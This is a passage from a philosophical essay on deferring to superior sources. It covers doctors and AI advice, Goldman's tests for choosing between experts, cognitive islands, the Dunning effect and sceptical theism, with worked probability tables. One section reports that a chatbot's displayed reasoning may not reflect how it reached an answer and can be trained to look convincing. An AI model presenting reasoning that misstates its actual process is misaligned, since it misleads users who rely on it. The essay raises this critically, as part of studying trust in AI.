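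On ordinary questions, Lange's rule and preemption both require the doctor to accept the answer. Under Lange's rule, though, she must also keep her own reasons in mind so that she can recognise an exception. Lange hopes this will preserve her skills, and says it gives people a reason, independent of moral or political values, to oversee AI. He may be too optimistic about skills, because a doctor who defers 99 times out of 100 might not get enough practice to notice the one case that is different.

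Lange also thinks few current systems meet the conditions for being authorities. Those that come close include medical imaging systems that have a narrow task, have passed rigorous clinical tests and let doctors question odd results.

### Whether AI can be an expert or an authority

Other philosophers deny that an AI system can have expertise, however accurate it is. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that an expert needs understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. They think a person who successfully makes such a system part of her own thinking forms a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. According to a summary by the University of Zurich's ethics institute, IBME, they grant AI systems on their own only weak authority, and only in certain contexts.

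In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), Eloïse Boisseau denies that people should treat human experts and AI systems alike as black boxes and trust both blindly. Boisseau is arguing against the common claim that laypeople may trust AI systems whose workings they cannot follow because they reasonably trust human experts whose thinking they cannot follow. Lange had pointed to one difference between the two. Human experts share enough background with other people that a listener can often work out roughly how they reached a view, and this is not true of many AI systems.

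Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They think the comparison survives Boisseau's objections, and that AI may be a new kind of case in which the same thing can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Part of this dispute is about the word "authority". Zagzebski was willing to call thermometers and satellite navigation systems authorities, while *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* notes that people don't usually think of clocks and calculators that way, because these devices have no expertise, judgement or responsibility. The disagreement arithmetic works for any source, even one that understands nothing, such as a thermometer.

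Understanding matters more when the person judging an answer needs to know why it is right. *Of Opaque Oracles* discusses AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and argues that scientists can rely on it without the kind of trust they place in colleagues. They do need good experimental evidence that it is reliable, from researchers they can trust to have tested it properly.

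This resembles Hardwig's chain, except that the patient's doctor had examined the evidence about her heart. A biologist who accepts a prediction from AlphaFold2 relies on people who checked how often its predictions for other proteins were correct, and perhaps nobody has separate evidence about the shape of her protein. If it is very different from the proteins they tested, their results give her much less reason to believe the prediction. She may also find no one who can tell her why the system produced it.

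## Judging the source instead of the claim

A patient who defers to her doctor must first find out that he is one. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates argues that only another doctor could do this. Medicine differs from other kinds of knowledge in its subject, health and disease, so anyone testing a man's claim to be a doctor must check whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether his treatments are right. Only someone who knows medicine can do that. Socrates concludes that people can tell experts from pretenders only in their own craft.

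Nearly eight centuries later, Augustine raised a similar difficulty about wisdom in *On the Profit of Believing*. He was writing to a friend who had joined the Manichees, a rival religious movement, and who mocked the Catholic Church for telling people to believe instead of teaching them. Many people claim to be wise, and they disagree with one another, so a fool who wants guidance has to choose among them. Augustine thought the fool had no way to tell who was wise, because a sign helps only someone who already knows what it signifies. A poor man who has seen gold can recognise it even if he owns none. But only the mind can see wisdom, and Augustine held that anyone who sees it has it. The fool does not have it, so he cannot recognise it in anyone else.

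Both arguments leave out results. A patient who cannot say why a treatment was right can still notice that she got better. One recovery proves little, since most colds clear up whatever the doctor does, but she could compare the doctor's patients with people who had the same illness and saw no doctor. Augustine's argument is harder to answer than Plato's because people don't agree on how to measure wisdom, just as they don't agree on how to measure moral perfection.

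Augustine's own solution was to rely on miracles. He said that fools use their eyes more readily than their minds, so God sent miracles to establish an authority they could follow until they were able to reason for themselves. He granted that authority may deceive them, but thought it worse for them never to follow any. Hobbes pointed out a weakness in miracles, which is that ignorant people marvel at natural things. But Goldman takes the same general approach in *Experts*, where he looks for signs of expertise that a judge can read without being an expert.

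Goldman considers a novice who must choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence she might have: the two experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two, each expert's interests and biases, and each expert's track record. How she can use this evidence depends on whether she lacks facts or ability.

Suppose a woman wants to buy a house with a crack in one wall. One engineer tells her the house is sinking, and another says the crack is old and harmless. Her aunt is a retired structural engineer who has never seen the house, so she has only an information gap. The buyer has a capacity gap, because she could not interpret the measurements even if she had all of them.

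### The experts' arguments

The aunt can assess the engineers' arguments directly. If the first engineer says that the clay under the foundations shrank in a dry summer, she knows what that would do to a wall, and she only has to find out whether the soil is clay. Each engineer may leave out facts that hurt his case, but the other has a reason to mention them. After reading both reports, she may have no information gap left.

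The buyer can follow very little of this. Goldman suggests that she watch how the argument goes. Suppose the first engineer has an apparent rebuttal whenever the second offers evidence, while the second never manages to answer the first. Although she cannot tell whether the rebuttals are correct, she can infer that the first engineer probably knows more, since that would explain his performance, and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect argumentative justification. He is more doubtful about speed and smoothness, which may show that an expert has already thought about the objections but may also come from coaching. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that a witness's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing manner, as in lawsuits.

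In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) thinks that even the pattern of rebuttals is nearly useless in the disputes that matter. Both sides in public arguments about climate change have sophisticated speakers who can answer any objection. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to come across better than a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

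A buyer can catch some unreliable experts by watching whether they answer rebuttals. If an engineer says that no house on this street has ever sunk, and only repeats himself when a rival names one that did, she can see without knowing any engineering that he has not replied. But a cleverer engineer would say that the other house had different foundations, and she could not tell whether that mattered. Answering rebuttals is therefore weaker evidence of reliability when the capacity gap is larger, because a source that reasons far better than she does can more easily produce replies she cannot fault.

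### How many experts agree

Goldman shows that even if the buyer asks ten more engineers and nine of them agree with the first, their agreement may give the buyer no reason to believe the first engineer.

Suppose she starts out thinking the house is as likely to be sinking as not. The first engineer would say it is sinking 80% of the time if it is, and 20% of the time if it isn't. He is four times as likely to say this if the house is sinking, so hearing it moves her odds from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

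Now a second engineer agrees with him. To find the new odds, she multiplies the old ones by

(chance that the second agrees with the first if the first is right) ÷ (chance that the second agrees with the first if the first is wrong).

| What the second engineer does | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if the first is wrong | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the house is sinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
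| Inspects the house independently | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |
| Reads the first report and looks for mistakes | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Usually goes along with the first, right or wrong | 80% | 80% | 1 | 80% |
| Repeats whatever the first says | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |

Only the engineers in the top two rows give her new evidence. Someone who always repeats the first engineer is as reliable as he is, but she learns nothing more from hearing the same answer again. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. If a hundred followers repeat the first engineer's answer, the probability that the house is sinking stays at 80%. If two engineers then inspect the house independently and both say that it is not sinking, the probability falls to 20%, although 101 people are on one side and two on the other. For this reason Goldman denies that creationists would deserve more belief than evolutionary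 scientists if they outnumbered them.

The second row matters because experts in the same field nearly always know of one another's work. An engineer who reads a colleague's report can still add evidence if he would have noticed some of its mistakes.

The aunt can see from the reports whether each engineer took his own measurements, and whether one error, such as a faulty soil map, could have misled them all. The buyer can at least ask each engineer whether he visited the house and whether he had already read the first report. The answers might reveal copying, but they are less likely to reveal that all the engineers learned the same mistaken rule as students. Goldman thinks such shared influences are common, so a novice should not assume that experts are independent just because she has heard nothing to the contrary.

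Levy adds that dependence is often good. A biologist relies on the theory of evolution without having tested it herself, and she ignores lines of research because colleagues who know them better have abandoned them. The right amount of reliance varies by field, and only someone who knows the field can tell when there is too much. People who reject a consensus exploit this. They admit that most experts disagree with them but blame groupthink, and a novice cannot easily tell whether they are right.

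### Ratings and credentials

Other experts can also help by rating the two engineers themselves. Goldman counts degrees and licences as such ratings. The people who award them certify that a candidate has mastered the methods, and accepts the facts, that they consider fundamental to the field, so a diploma in astrology shows that its holder has met other astrologers' standards.

American courts have long relied on experts to vouch for other experts. Goldman explains that from 1923 to 1993, courts tested scientific testimony by whether its underlying principle had gained general acceptance in its field. In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced this test with looser criteria, which still included general acceptance and added peer-reviewed publication.

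The aunt can learn a good deal from a credential because she knows what each engineering qualification covers, and whether it includes foundations or only roofs. The buyer can check that the certificate is genuine, but to know how much to trust it she would have to judge the people who issued it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt, even though their profession took credentials seriously.

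The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful. She ranks people from those with a first degree up to active researchers and winners of major awards, and thinks a simple internet search will show where someone stands. Levy replies that in lasting disputes, people on both sides have excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, a scientist who helped the campaign against climate science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. The campaigners also set up their own institutions and prizes. Anderson's ranking would still help the buyer if one of the engineers had no qualification.

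### Interests and biases

When two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, common sense favours the other. An interest can also distort an honest opinion. To show how much it may matter, Goldman reports a 1999 comparison of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

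If the nonprofit analyses were all correct and both groups studied equally good drugs, 38 of every 100 company analyses should have been unfavourable. Only 5 were, so at least 33 of the 95 favourable ones, or about a third, would be wrong. The true share may be smaller, because companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs they already expected to do well. An unfavourable conclusion from a company's own study deserves extra weight, like the dishonest dentist's advice to leave a tooth alone.

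Goldman says that an expert's interests are among the easier things for a novice to find out. If the first engineer also sells the steel supports that a sinking house would need, anyone can tell the buyer. It is harder for her to know what to do with that fact, since an engineer who profits from bad news may still be right. Because she can't set his interest aside and check his measurements, as the aunt can, she can only trust him less, and she has to guess how much less.

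A novice is worse off when a whole field shares a bias. Researchers who compete for money may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, and then their agreement and their ratings of one another will reflect the same exaggeration. Levy points out that many scientists' salaries depend on winning grants, so people who reject climate science can accuse climate scientists of having financial motives too. He thinks a novice who is really unsure would struggle to show that the two sides aren't equally corrupt, though he doesn't believe they are. The tobacco industry made this harder still by paying for research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, so a reader who checked those findings would have found them to be true.

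### Track records and the eclipse

A novice's best evidence may be how often each expert has been right before, but it is not obvious how she could get it. To count an expert's correct answers, she must know which answers are correct, and that takes knowledge of the field that she doesn't have.

Goldman answers that a novice can be unable to check a statement at one time but able to check it later. His example is that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000, when he was writing, an ordinary person could only guess whether this was true. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to find out by looking up.

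Suppose a novice has a copy of an astronomer's predictions from 2000, including one of an eclipse. If the eclipse happens, she knows he was right about something that novices could not have known when he wrote it down. If his other predictions keep coming true, she can infer that he had information or methods that ordinary people lack, without knowing what they were or learning any astronomy. So Plato was wrong to think that only a doctor could test a doctor, at least when the doctor predicts what will happen.

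Luck is a poor explanation of such a record when there are many possible answers. Someone who picks a day at random has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the date of a year's only eclipse, and about a 1 in 133,000 chance of doing so for two years. Goldman makes the same point about doctors, who choose one treatment from tens of thousands, and about the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon.

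Luck is more of a problem with yes-or-no predictions, especially if the judge does not see all of them. Suppose a swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share price will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. Each week he writes again only to those who received the correct prediction, and splits them in the same way. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row, even though the swindler knows nothing about shares.

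The buyer can use Goldman's method on the two engineers by asking each of them, in writing, how wide the crack will be in six months. If the first says it will grow by at least three millimetres and the second says it will not change, she can measure it herself. The aunt could work out what each theory predicts and choose the most revealing test, but the buyer depends on the engineers to name one. She may also lose the house while she waits. A juror has a similar problem, because she cannot adjourn the trial to look into the witnesses' past cases.

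Novices can extend their trust from the few experts they have tested to others. If an engineer has repeatedly been right, the people he trained probably share some of his methods, and his opinion of other engineers is some evidence of their competence. Goldman argues that a good track record can in this way give novices a reason to trust credentials and agreement among experts, which they could not evaluate on their own.

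But a track record can seem to show more than it does. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a customer's brake pads. If the new brakes work, the customer knows he can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. She could compare his advice with what her friends' mechanics tell them, but her friends may drive differently.

Sometimes even experts disagree about the record. Levy cites estimates that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra deaths from cancer in richer countries. But other research finds that deaths from all causes tend to fall during a recession. A novice can't use the death toll to decide which economist to believe if specialists still disagree about what it was.

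Success with one kind of question may also not carry over to another. Kelvin had an outstanding record in physics, and the public could see some of it, since his instruments received messages through the transatlantic telegraph cable. None of that work depended on how rock behaves over millions of years. His record gave Perry's friends good reason to trust his arithmetic, but much less reason to trust his assumption that the Earth's interior was rigid.

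### Whether choosing an expert takes expertise

Levy accepts that people use all five kinds of evidence and that this evidence sometimes helps them. But he argues that it fails when they need it most, when they have no idea whom to trust or already trust the wrong people.

Levy starts from what philosophers call epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field settles a question in another by his own assessment of the evidence. A virologist may know how a virus evolves without being able to say whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. If he learns that he has been trespassing, he has a defeater for his conclusion. Levy then applies this to novices. A novice needs knowledge of the field to judge whether the experts on one side are independent enough, or whether one source of funding is more corrupting than another. She is even less qualified to make such a judgement than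 the virologist, so she has the same defeater.

Levy thinks people use this evidence to extend the trust they already have, rather than to work out whom to trust from scratch. Someone who trusts a university will trust a professor who has a degree from it. Readers of the *New York Times* and viewers of Fox News both see a caption that gives an expert's name and position, and both reasonably believe it because they trust the people who chose the expert. Those who end up trusting the wrong experts have usually checked their credentials, but against institutions that don't deserve their trust.

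Levy's argument is convincing about long public disputes, but these are unusually hard cases. As he says, if an easily understood track record could settle a dispute, it would usually have done so already. The resident of Santa Fe trusted the astronomer because he had predicted an eclipse and she saw it happen, not because a university or a newspaper vouched for him. So at least some trust does not depend on earlier trust, and Goldman can build on it. But getting from an eclipse to a forecast of the climate in 2100 takes many more steps, and a novice has to take most of them on someone's word.

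Levy doubts that better advice would help novices much, and would rather change the information they see. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew who sold their food, governments and trade associations found ways to guarantee its quality. Levy wants similar arrangements for information, so that reliable news reaches more people and experts are easier to notice than charlatans. Somebody would have to decide which sources are reliable, and he acknowledges that governments and companies might abuse that power.

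### Fields that outsiders cannot test

Goldman's method needs something a novice can observe, and some fields may never provide it. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if people need expertise in it to evaluate its experts. This happens when the field has no test of expertise that an outsider can use and no link to another field that has one.

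Structural engineering is not a cognitive island, because anyone can see a building fall down. The second condition also excludes many abstract subjects. Most people can't test a theory of how electrons move through a crystal, but they can see that a telephone works, and the engineers who designed its chips relied on that theory. Nguyen's main candidates for cognitive islands are morality and the arts. If two critics disagree about whether a novel is profound, no later event will show an outsider which of them was right.

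Some philosophers have concluded that nobody who needs an expert on a cognitive island can find one. Nguyen thinks this goes too far, but he warns of "runaway echo chambers". A person with poor moral judgement picks an adviser who seems wise to her. His advice makes her judgement worse, and she then uses it to pick the next adviser, though she may be sincere and careful at each stage.

The same superior source can give both kinds of advice. A doctor with an excellent record may be able to tell a patient how long she is likely to live with and without an operation, and other patients' results will support his estimate. His record gives her little reason to accept his judgment on whether three extra months are worth the pain, but she may not notice this if he gives both answers with the same confidence.

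### Whether people recognise greater skill

The psychologist David Dunning is best known for evidence that people who do badly at a task often don't realise how badly they are doing. In a review, *Dunning Kruger Effect*, he argues that their ignorance both causes their mistakes and stops them from recognising when they are making one or when other people are choosing more wisely. He extends the idea from how people rate themselves to how they rate others, which he calls the "predicament of the flawed evaluator", and says that people often fail to recognise high competence or even genius in those around them.

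A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose three people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and a judge without an answer key marks their answers by her own opinions. Her errors are independent of theirs.

| Questions the person gets right | Average mark from a judge who is right 60% of the time | Average mark from a judge who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 59 | 86 |
| 80 | 56 | 74 |
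| 60 | 52 | 58 |

The better judge sees large differences between the three, but the weaker judge scores the best only seven marks above the worst. Chance typically moves each score by about five marks, so she could easily put them in the wrong order. A judge who was right only half the time would give all three the same score on average, however good they were.

She may not notice that her marking is poor. If a friend had learned the subject from the same bad book and made all the same mistakes as her, she would give him 100, and the person who got 95 right would seem to her much less able. Someone like her could enter one of Nguyen's runaway echo chambers just by marking honestly.

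The model applies only to judges who use their own opinions as the standard. With an answer key, the weaker judge could mark as accurately as anyone. An eclipse, a chess result, or a crack that widens when an engineer said it would can serve as an answer key. This may be why beginners have no trouble recognising a chess champion, while the king of Siam misjudged the ambassador.

### Reasoning that looks like expertise

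The king underestimated his source's ability, but people can also overestimate a source, and the reasoning that chatbots display may encourage this. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* makes a conceptual argument for this view, drawing on other researchers' experiments.

The argument is that displayed steps that look like thinking encourage people to treat the system as something that could reason for them, and that they defer to it if they also believe it is better at the task than they are. Seeing it as able to think is not enough, since people would not ask just anyone who can think to calculate a dose of medicine. People thought of machines as precise and objective long before chatbots, and a fluent explanation can make a machine seem to have human understanding as well.

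The displayed steps may not describe how the system reached its answer. Users often see only a summary, or a label such as "analysing", and researchers have found that even the full text can leave out what led to the answer. A user who judges the system by these steps is inferring ability from a performance, as the house buyer did when she watched the engineers argue. A developer can train a system to produce convincing steps.

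In one experiment the article cites, clinicians saw AI recommendations with different kinds of explanation. Many did not notice when two explanations prioritized opposite features. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some said, "the model must know something I don't". A superior source might know something they did not, but this reasoning would excuse any error the system made, and a clinician who always relied on it could never find out that the system was not superior.

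Expertise offers some protection. In experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, laypeople who saw AI explanations were more inclined to accept the system's advice uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. This fits Dunning's argument, because the laypeople had less knowledge of their own to help them spot mistakes. Explanations may therefore be least useful to the people with the largest capacity gap, who seem to need them most.

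*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* contrasts chatbots with household machines. Someone whose washing machine keeps underestimating how long a wash will take soon learns to ignore the estimate, because she sees when each wash finishes. Chatbot users could often check the answers they get too, but few seem to. In a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, fewer than 1% of users clicked a link to a source. A user who never checks has no track record by which to judge the chatbot, however many questions she has asked.

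Even users who check may draw too broad a conclusion. A human radiologist who can recognise pneumonia in a chest scan usually has wider training, so people are used to treating one skill as a sign of others. An AI system that recognises pneumonia just as well may still miss rarer diseases.

The philosopher Alex John London thinks that doctors should judge AI systems as they judge drugs. Doctors often don't know exactly how a drug works, but they know from clinical trials that it helps a certain group of patients. Such a trial is a carefully collected track record. Many earlier studies claimed that AI had outperformed clinicians, but a systematic review found that only a tiny fraction were careful enough to support the claim.

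## Suspending judgement about a superior being's reasons

Suppose a patient trusts her doctor, but he refuses to give her a painkiller, which looks wrong to her. He doesn't explain why, and nothing she knows explains it. She could conclude that he has no good reason and blame him. Or she could suspend judgement, because doctors often have reasons that would not occur to a patient. Philosophers have studied this choice most closely in the case of God. They ask whether people who see no reason for God to allow some terrible suffering may conclude that he has none.

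Theism is belief in a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Sceptical theists hold that if such a God exists, people should not expect to see his reasons for much of the suffering he allows, and that many arguments from suffering to atheism therefore fail. Perrine and Wykstra (2017), in *Skeptical Theism*, call the name a misnomer, because even an atheist could accept both claims and reject theism on other grounds.

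### Rowe's fawn

The philosopher William Rowe published a much-discussed argument from suffering in 1979. In his example, lightning starts a forest fire that horribly burns a fawn, which suffers for five days before it dies. Rowe (2006), in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, points out that people do not credit fawns with free will, so nobody can explain the suffering as a result of the fawn's own choices. It does not seem to improve the fawn's character either. Slightly simplified, his argument is:

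1. God would prevent any intense suffering unless preventing it would lose a greater good or allow something at least as bad.
2. Some intense suffering serves no such purpose.
3. Therefore, God does not exist.

The argument is valid, and many theists accept the first premise. The dispute is about whether any suffering is pointless in this sense. Rowe reasoned that people find no good that would justify God in letting the fawn suffer, however hard they look, so there appears to be none, and so there probably is none. Sceptical theists call this a "noseeum" inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, the name comes from a biting insect usually too small to see.

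### Wykstra's condition

In 1984 Stephen Wykstra objected to the step from "we see no reason" to "there appears to be no reason". He proposed that a person may say something appears to be so only if she can reasonably believe that, given her abilities and how she has used them, she would probably have noticed a difference if it were not so.

A woman who opens her fridge and sees no milk can say that there appears to be none, because she would probably have seen a carton if there were one. A doctor who picks a needle up off the floor and sees no germs on it can't say that it appears to be free of germs, because it would look the same with germs on it. Rowe accepted that we can say something appears to be absent only if we would probably have noticed it had it been there. He and Wykstra disagreed about whether we would probably notice God's reasons if they existed.

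The difference between these cases is one of likelihoods. Suppose the judge starts with even odds on whether something is there, and never seems to see a thing that is absent. When she looks and sees nothing, she should multiply the odds that it is absent by

1 ÷ (chance that she would miss it if it were there).

| What she looks for | Chance of missing it if it is there | Odds multiplied by | Chance that it is absent |
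|---|---|---|---|
| Milk in her fridge | 5% | 20 | 95% |
| A reason she would find one time in ten | 90% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Germs on a needle | 100% | 1 | 50% |

Wykstra and Perrine, in *Foundations of skeptical theism*, later defended the condition by restating it in terms of such probabilities. In this version, evidence can move an undecided person to believe a claim only if she would have had less than a 50% chance of getting that evidence if the claim were false. Of the three cases, only the milk case meets this condition.

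Justin McBrayer argued that Wykstra's condition rules out ordinary induction. Suppose a child has slept at nap time every day for three months. Her parents can reasonably conclude that she is asleep at nap time today, but if she were awake, her record would be the same. Probabilities help answer this objection because a child who is awake today is more likely to be one who often skips her nap, and such a child would probably not have slept every day for three months.

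The middle row of the table shows that evidence can fail Wykstra's condition and still give a claim some support. In 1984 he claimed that suffering was no evidence for atheism. That would be true only if people were as certain to miss God's reasons as they are to miss germs. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* reports that he later called this claim "reckless". He came to accept that suffering is some evidence for atheism, but not enough to justify an undecided person in becoming an atheist.

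### Whether unexplained suffering adds up

Many pieces of weak evidence can add up to strong evidence. Suppose that if God exists, a person has a 90% chance of missing his reason for each instance of suffering, and that these chances are independent. She would miss all of ten reasons 35% of the time, and all of fifty about 0.5% of the time. If God does not exist, she is certain to find no such reason, as Rowe pointed out. So if she began with even odds, fifty unexplained cases would make it 99.5% likely that God does not exist.

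But her failures may all have the same cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that God, if he exists, would always make his reasons clear, and a 90% chance that they would always be beyond her. She still has a 90% chance of missing one reason, but now she also has a 90% chance of missing all fifty. The first unexplained case rules out a God who always makes his reasons clear. The other 49 give her no further evidence, so the chance that God does not exist stays at 53%.

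The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to evidence about the solar system. A single sunset counts against the theory that the Earth orbits the Sun with the same side always facing it, but a million more sunsets do not count against the theory that the Earth orbits the Sun and also spins.

The real figure is probably between these extremes. It depends on how likely a good God would be to have reasons that people cannot see, and sceptical theists try to settle this with analogies.

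### Infants, parents and chess players

Wykstra suggested that God's wisdom is to ours roughly as an adult's is to a one-month-old infant's. A baby cannot understand why her parents let a nurse stick a needle in her leg, and Wykstra thought people were no more likely to understand most of God's purposes.

Rowe replied that the analogy shows only that God would know of goods that people do not, such as goods in the distant future, and not that God allows present suffering for their sake. Wykstra answered that the wiser and kinder parents are, the more they do for a future their child cannot imagine, for example by saving for her education.

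Rowe also thought the analogy worked against Wykstra. Loving parents who let a doctor hurt their child stay with her and comfort her as much as they can, but many people who suffer terribly feel no such comfort from God. Even if God could not explain his reasons to them, he could presumably let them know that he had some. Sceptical theists reply that he may have a hidden reason for staying silent too. That is possible, but this reply makes the analogy much less useful to them. If parents' behaviour is a good guide to God's, it is a reason to expect him to comfort people as well as to have hidden purposes.

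Another analogy compares people to a chess beginner watching a grandmaster. The beginner knows the grandmaster is trying to win but often cannot see how a particular move will help. Similarly, people might already know the good for which God allows some suffering but not see how the two are connected.

But the beginner does not really suspend judgement about the grandmaster, because she knows his record. Suppose 95 out of 100 queen sacrifices by grandmasters are sound, but only 5 out of 100 by beginners. She may be equally baffled by all of them, so what she should believe about a move depends almost entirely on who played it. Sceptical theism implies that her bafflement does not prove the move was a blunder, but it does not imply that the move was good.

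### A sample of possible goods

Rowe later gave up the claim about appearances and argued by ordinary induction instead. He reasoned that no good we know of would justify God in allowing the fawn's suffering or the rape and murder of a five-year-old girl, so probably no good at all would. People reason the same way when they infer from the iron they have observed that all iron sinks.

An induction of this kind is only as good as its sample. A gardener who has grown nothing but habaneros should not draw conclusions about every kind of hot pepper. The philosopher Michael Bergmann argued that people are in a similar position with good and evil. In his view, they have no good reason to think that:

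- the possible goods they know of are representative of all possible goods;
- the possible evils they know of are representative of all possible evils;
- the cases they know of in which a good requires someone to allow an evil are representative of all such cases;
- the value they see in a complicated state of affairs is the value it really has.

Bergmann does not claim that the sample is unrepresentative, since he would have to know about the other goods to say that. Secular Frontier's *Erik Wielenberg’s argument re sceptical theism defended and developed* (2014) explains that on this kind of view, people cannot say that the chance of pointless suffering is high, low or anything in between. Wykstra in effect puts a high figure in the "chance of missing it" column of the table, while Bergmann leaves it blank. Without that figure, the judge cannot work out the odds, so she can neither use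 the fawn as evidence for atheism nor show that it is only weak evidence.

Paul Draper tried to avoid the problem by comparing explanations. He argued that the pattern of pleasure and pain in the world is much easier to explain if no supernatural person, kind or cruel, is responsible for it than if God is. Peter van Inwagen replied that nobody can tell how much suffering to expect if God exists, because that would require knowing whether a world with regular laws of nature could contain creatures like us and much less pain. He compared philosophers who think they know this to a sailor in Homer's time who correctly judges that a mountain is about thirty miles away, then uses the same method to conclude that the sun is also about thirty miles away.

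The sailor judges distances well, but only to things he could sail to. The point at which people's sense of what is possible stops being reliable is harder to identify. Van Inwagen thinks people can know, for example, that President Kennedy might have died of natural causes. Critics answer that nobody can give a detailed description of a world where this happened either, so his standard may rule out ordinary knowledge as well.

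### Conduct a limited judge can still condemn

Perrine and Wykstra argue that even if God may have hidden reasons for any suffering, a world where every creature was in agony forever could still be evidence against him. They imagine a state university with more than 100,000 employees. An outsider usually cannot tell whether one of its financial decisions was irresponsible, because she knows so little about its loans, taxes and buildings. But she could tell that a decision to close the chemistry department and fill its laboratories with arcade games was irresponsible.

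A good university president might well make a cut an outsider could not understand, but would almost never make that particular cut. The patient can judge her doctor in the same way. Good doctors quite often have hidden reasons for refusing a painkiller, so she should be slow to blame him for refusing. If he offers her the painkiller for an envelope of cash, she can be much more confident that he is doing something wrong.

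She can do this because she knows something about how good doctors behave. For the case of God, Bergmann proposes the principle that God would not create a world in which every creature's life was bad on balance. Perrine and Wykstra point out that a sceptical theist would have to show that her own scepticism does not undermine her reasons for this principle. This seems difficult, because if she cannot tell whether some unknown good justifies the fawn's five days of suffering, it is not obvious how she can tell that none would justify something worse.

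### Whether to help someone who is suffering

Michael Almeida and Graham Oppy argued in 2003 that sceptical theists should also doubt their own moral decisions. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, gives the example of a walker who finds a small child tied to a tree in the woods, bleeding and close to death. Most people would free the child and call an ambulance. A sceptical theist believes the suffering may be necessary for some greater good, so for all she knows, helping would prevent it.

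Uncertainty alone does not lead to this result. Suppose saving the child has a value of 100, and that it will also have hidden consequences worth either plus or minus 1,000. If the walker thinks these are equally likely, they cancel out on average, and she should help. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that they are bad, the expected value of helping is

100 + (0.4 × 1,000) − (0.6 × 1,000) = −100,

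and she should walk on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody knows all the consequences of what they do, whatever their religion. The objection therefore works only if sceptical theists have some special reason to expect that helping will do hidden harm.

If a theist really cannot guess God's plans, she has no more reason to think that they require the child to die than that they require her to step in. She believes that God has so far had a good reason not to free the child himself, but he has also allowed her to find the child, and for all she knows he did so because he wanted her to help.

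Sceptical theists also answer that the greater good may come from God allowing suffering, not from the suffering itself. A mother who wants her son to become responsible may let him decide whether to do his homework. She does not want him to get a bad mark, and a friend who persuades him to do the work does not spoil her plan. In the same way, God might allow people to hurt or neglect one another so that they can choose not to. This gives the walker a good reason to help, but it does not explain the suffering of a fawn that nobody could have saved.

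Bergmann and Michael Rea answer more simply that God has commanded people to prevent suffering. A believer can act on this command without working out the consequences, but only if she can trust what God tells her.

### Whether a good God might lie

Locke assumed that whatever God reveals is true. Wielenberg (2010) argues in *Sceptical theism and divine lies* that sceptical theists are not entitled to this assumption. On their view, people cannot conclude that God has no reason to allow the fawn's suffering just because they see none. By the same reasoning, people cannot conclude from failing to see a reason for God to lie to them that he has none.

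The man in the earlier example, who was about 86% sure that a message came from God and that he had understood it, must multiply that figure by the chance that God would tell him the truth. If that chance is 99%, the result is 85%. If he has no idea what the chance is, he knows only that the result cannot be higher than 86%. The problem is worst for claims people have no other way to check, such as a promise of life after death.

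McBrayer and Swenson, quoted in Secular Frontier's *Wielenberg’s Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson’s response* (2013), reply that other things being equal, God would tell people only the truth. They say sceptical theists doubt only judgements about what God would do all things considered. But the man needs to know whether God is telling the truth in this message, and in this case other things may not be equal. Other things being equal, God would also prevent a fawn from burning. If this kind of presumption is strong enough to make God's word trustworthy, Rowe can ask why it isn't strong enough to make the fawn's burning evidence against God. Secular Frontier calls it "inconsistent and partisan" to doubt people's insight into God's reasons in one case and not in the other.

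Segal maintains in *Sceptical theism and divine truths* that Wielenberg's argument is less plausible than the sceptical theists' case against the noseeum inference, so they can keep their own argument and reject his. *Sceptical theism and a lying God* defends Wielenberg against these replies and adds two new arguments for his conclusion.

Bergmann's reply seems more promising. He holds that people can know things without first ruling out that God is deceiving them. Someone who sees a chair can trust her eyes unless she has evidence that they are misleading her. Burge and Foley thought that hearers have a similar default entitlement to believe what others tell them, and a believer might extend it to what God tells her. But the believer may lose this entitlement once she admits that she cannot say how likely God is to lie.

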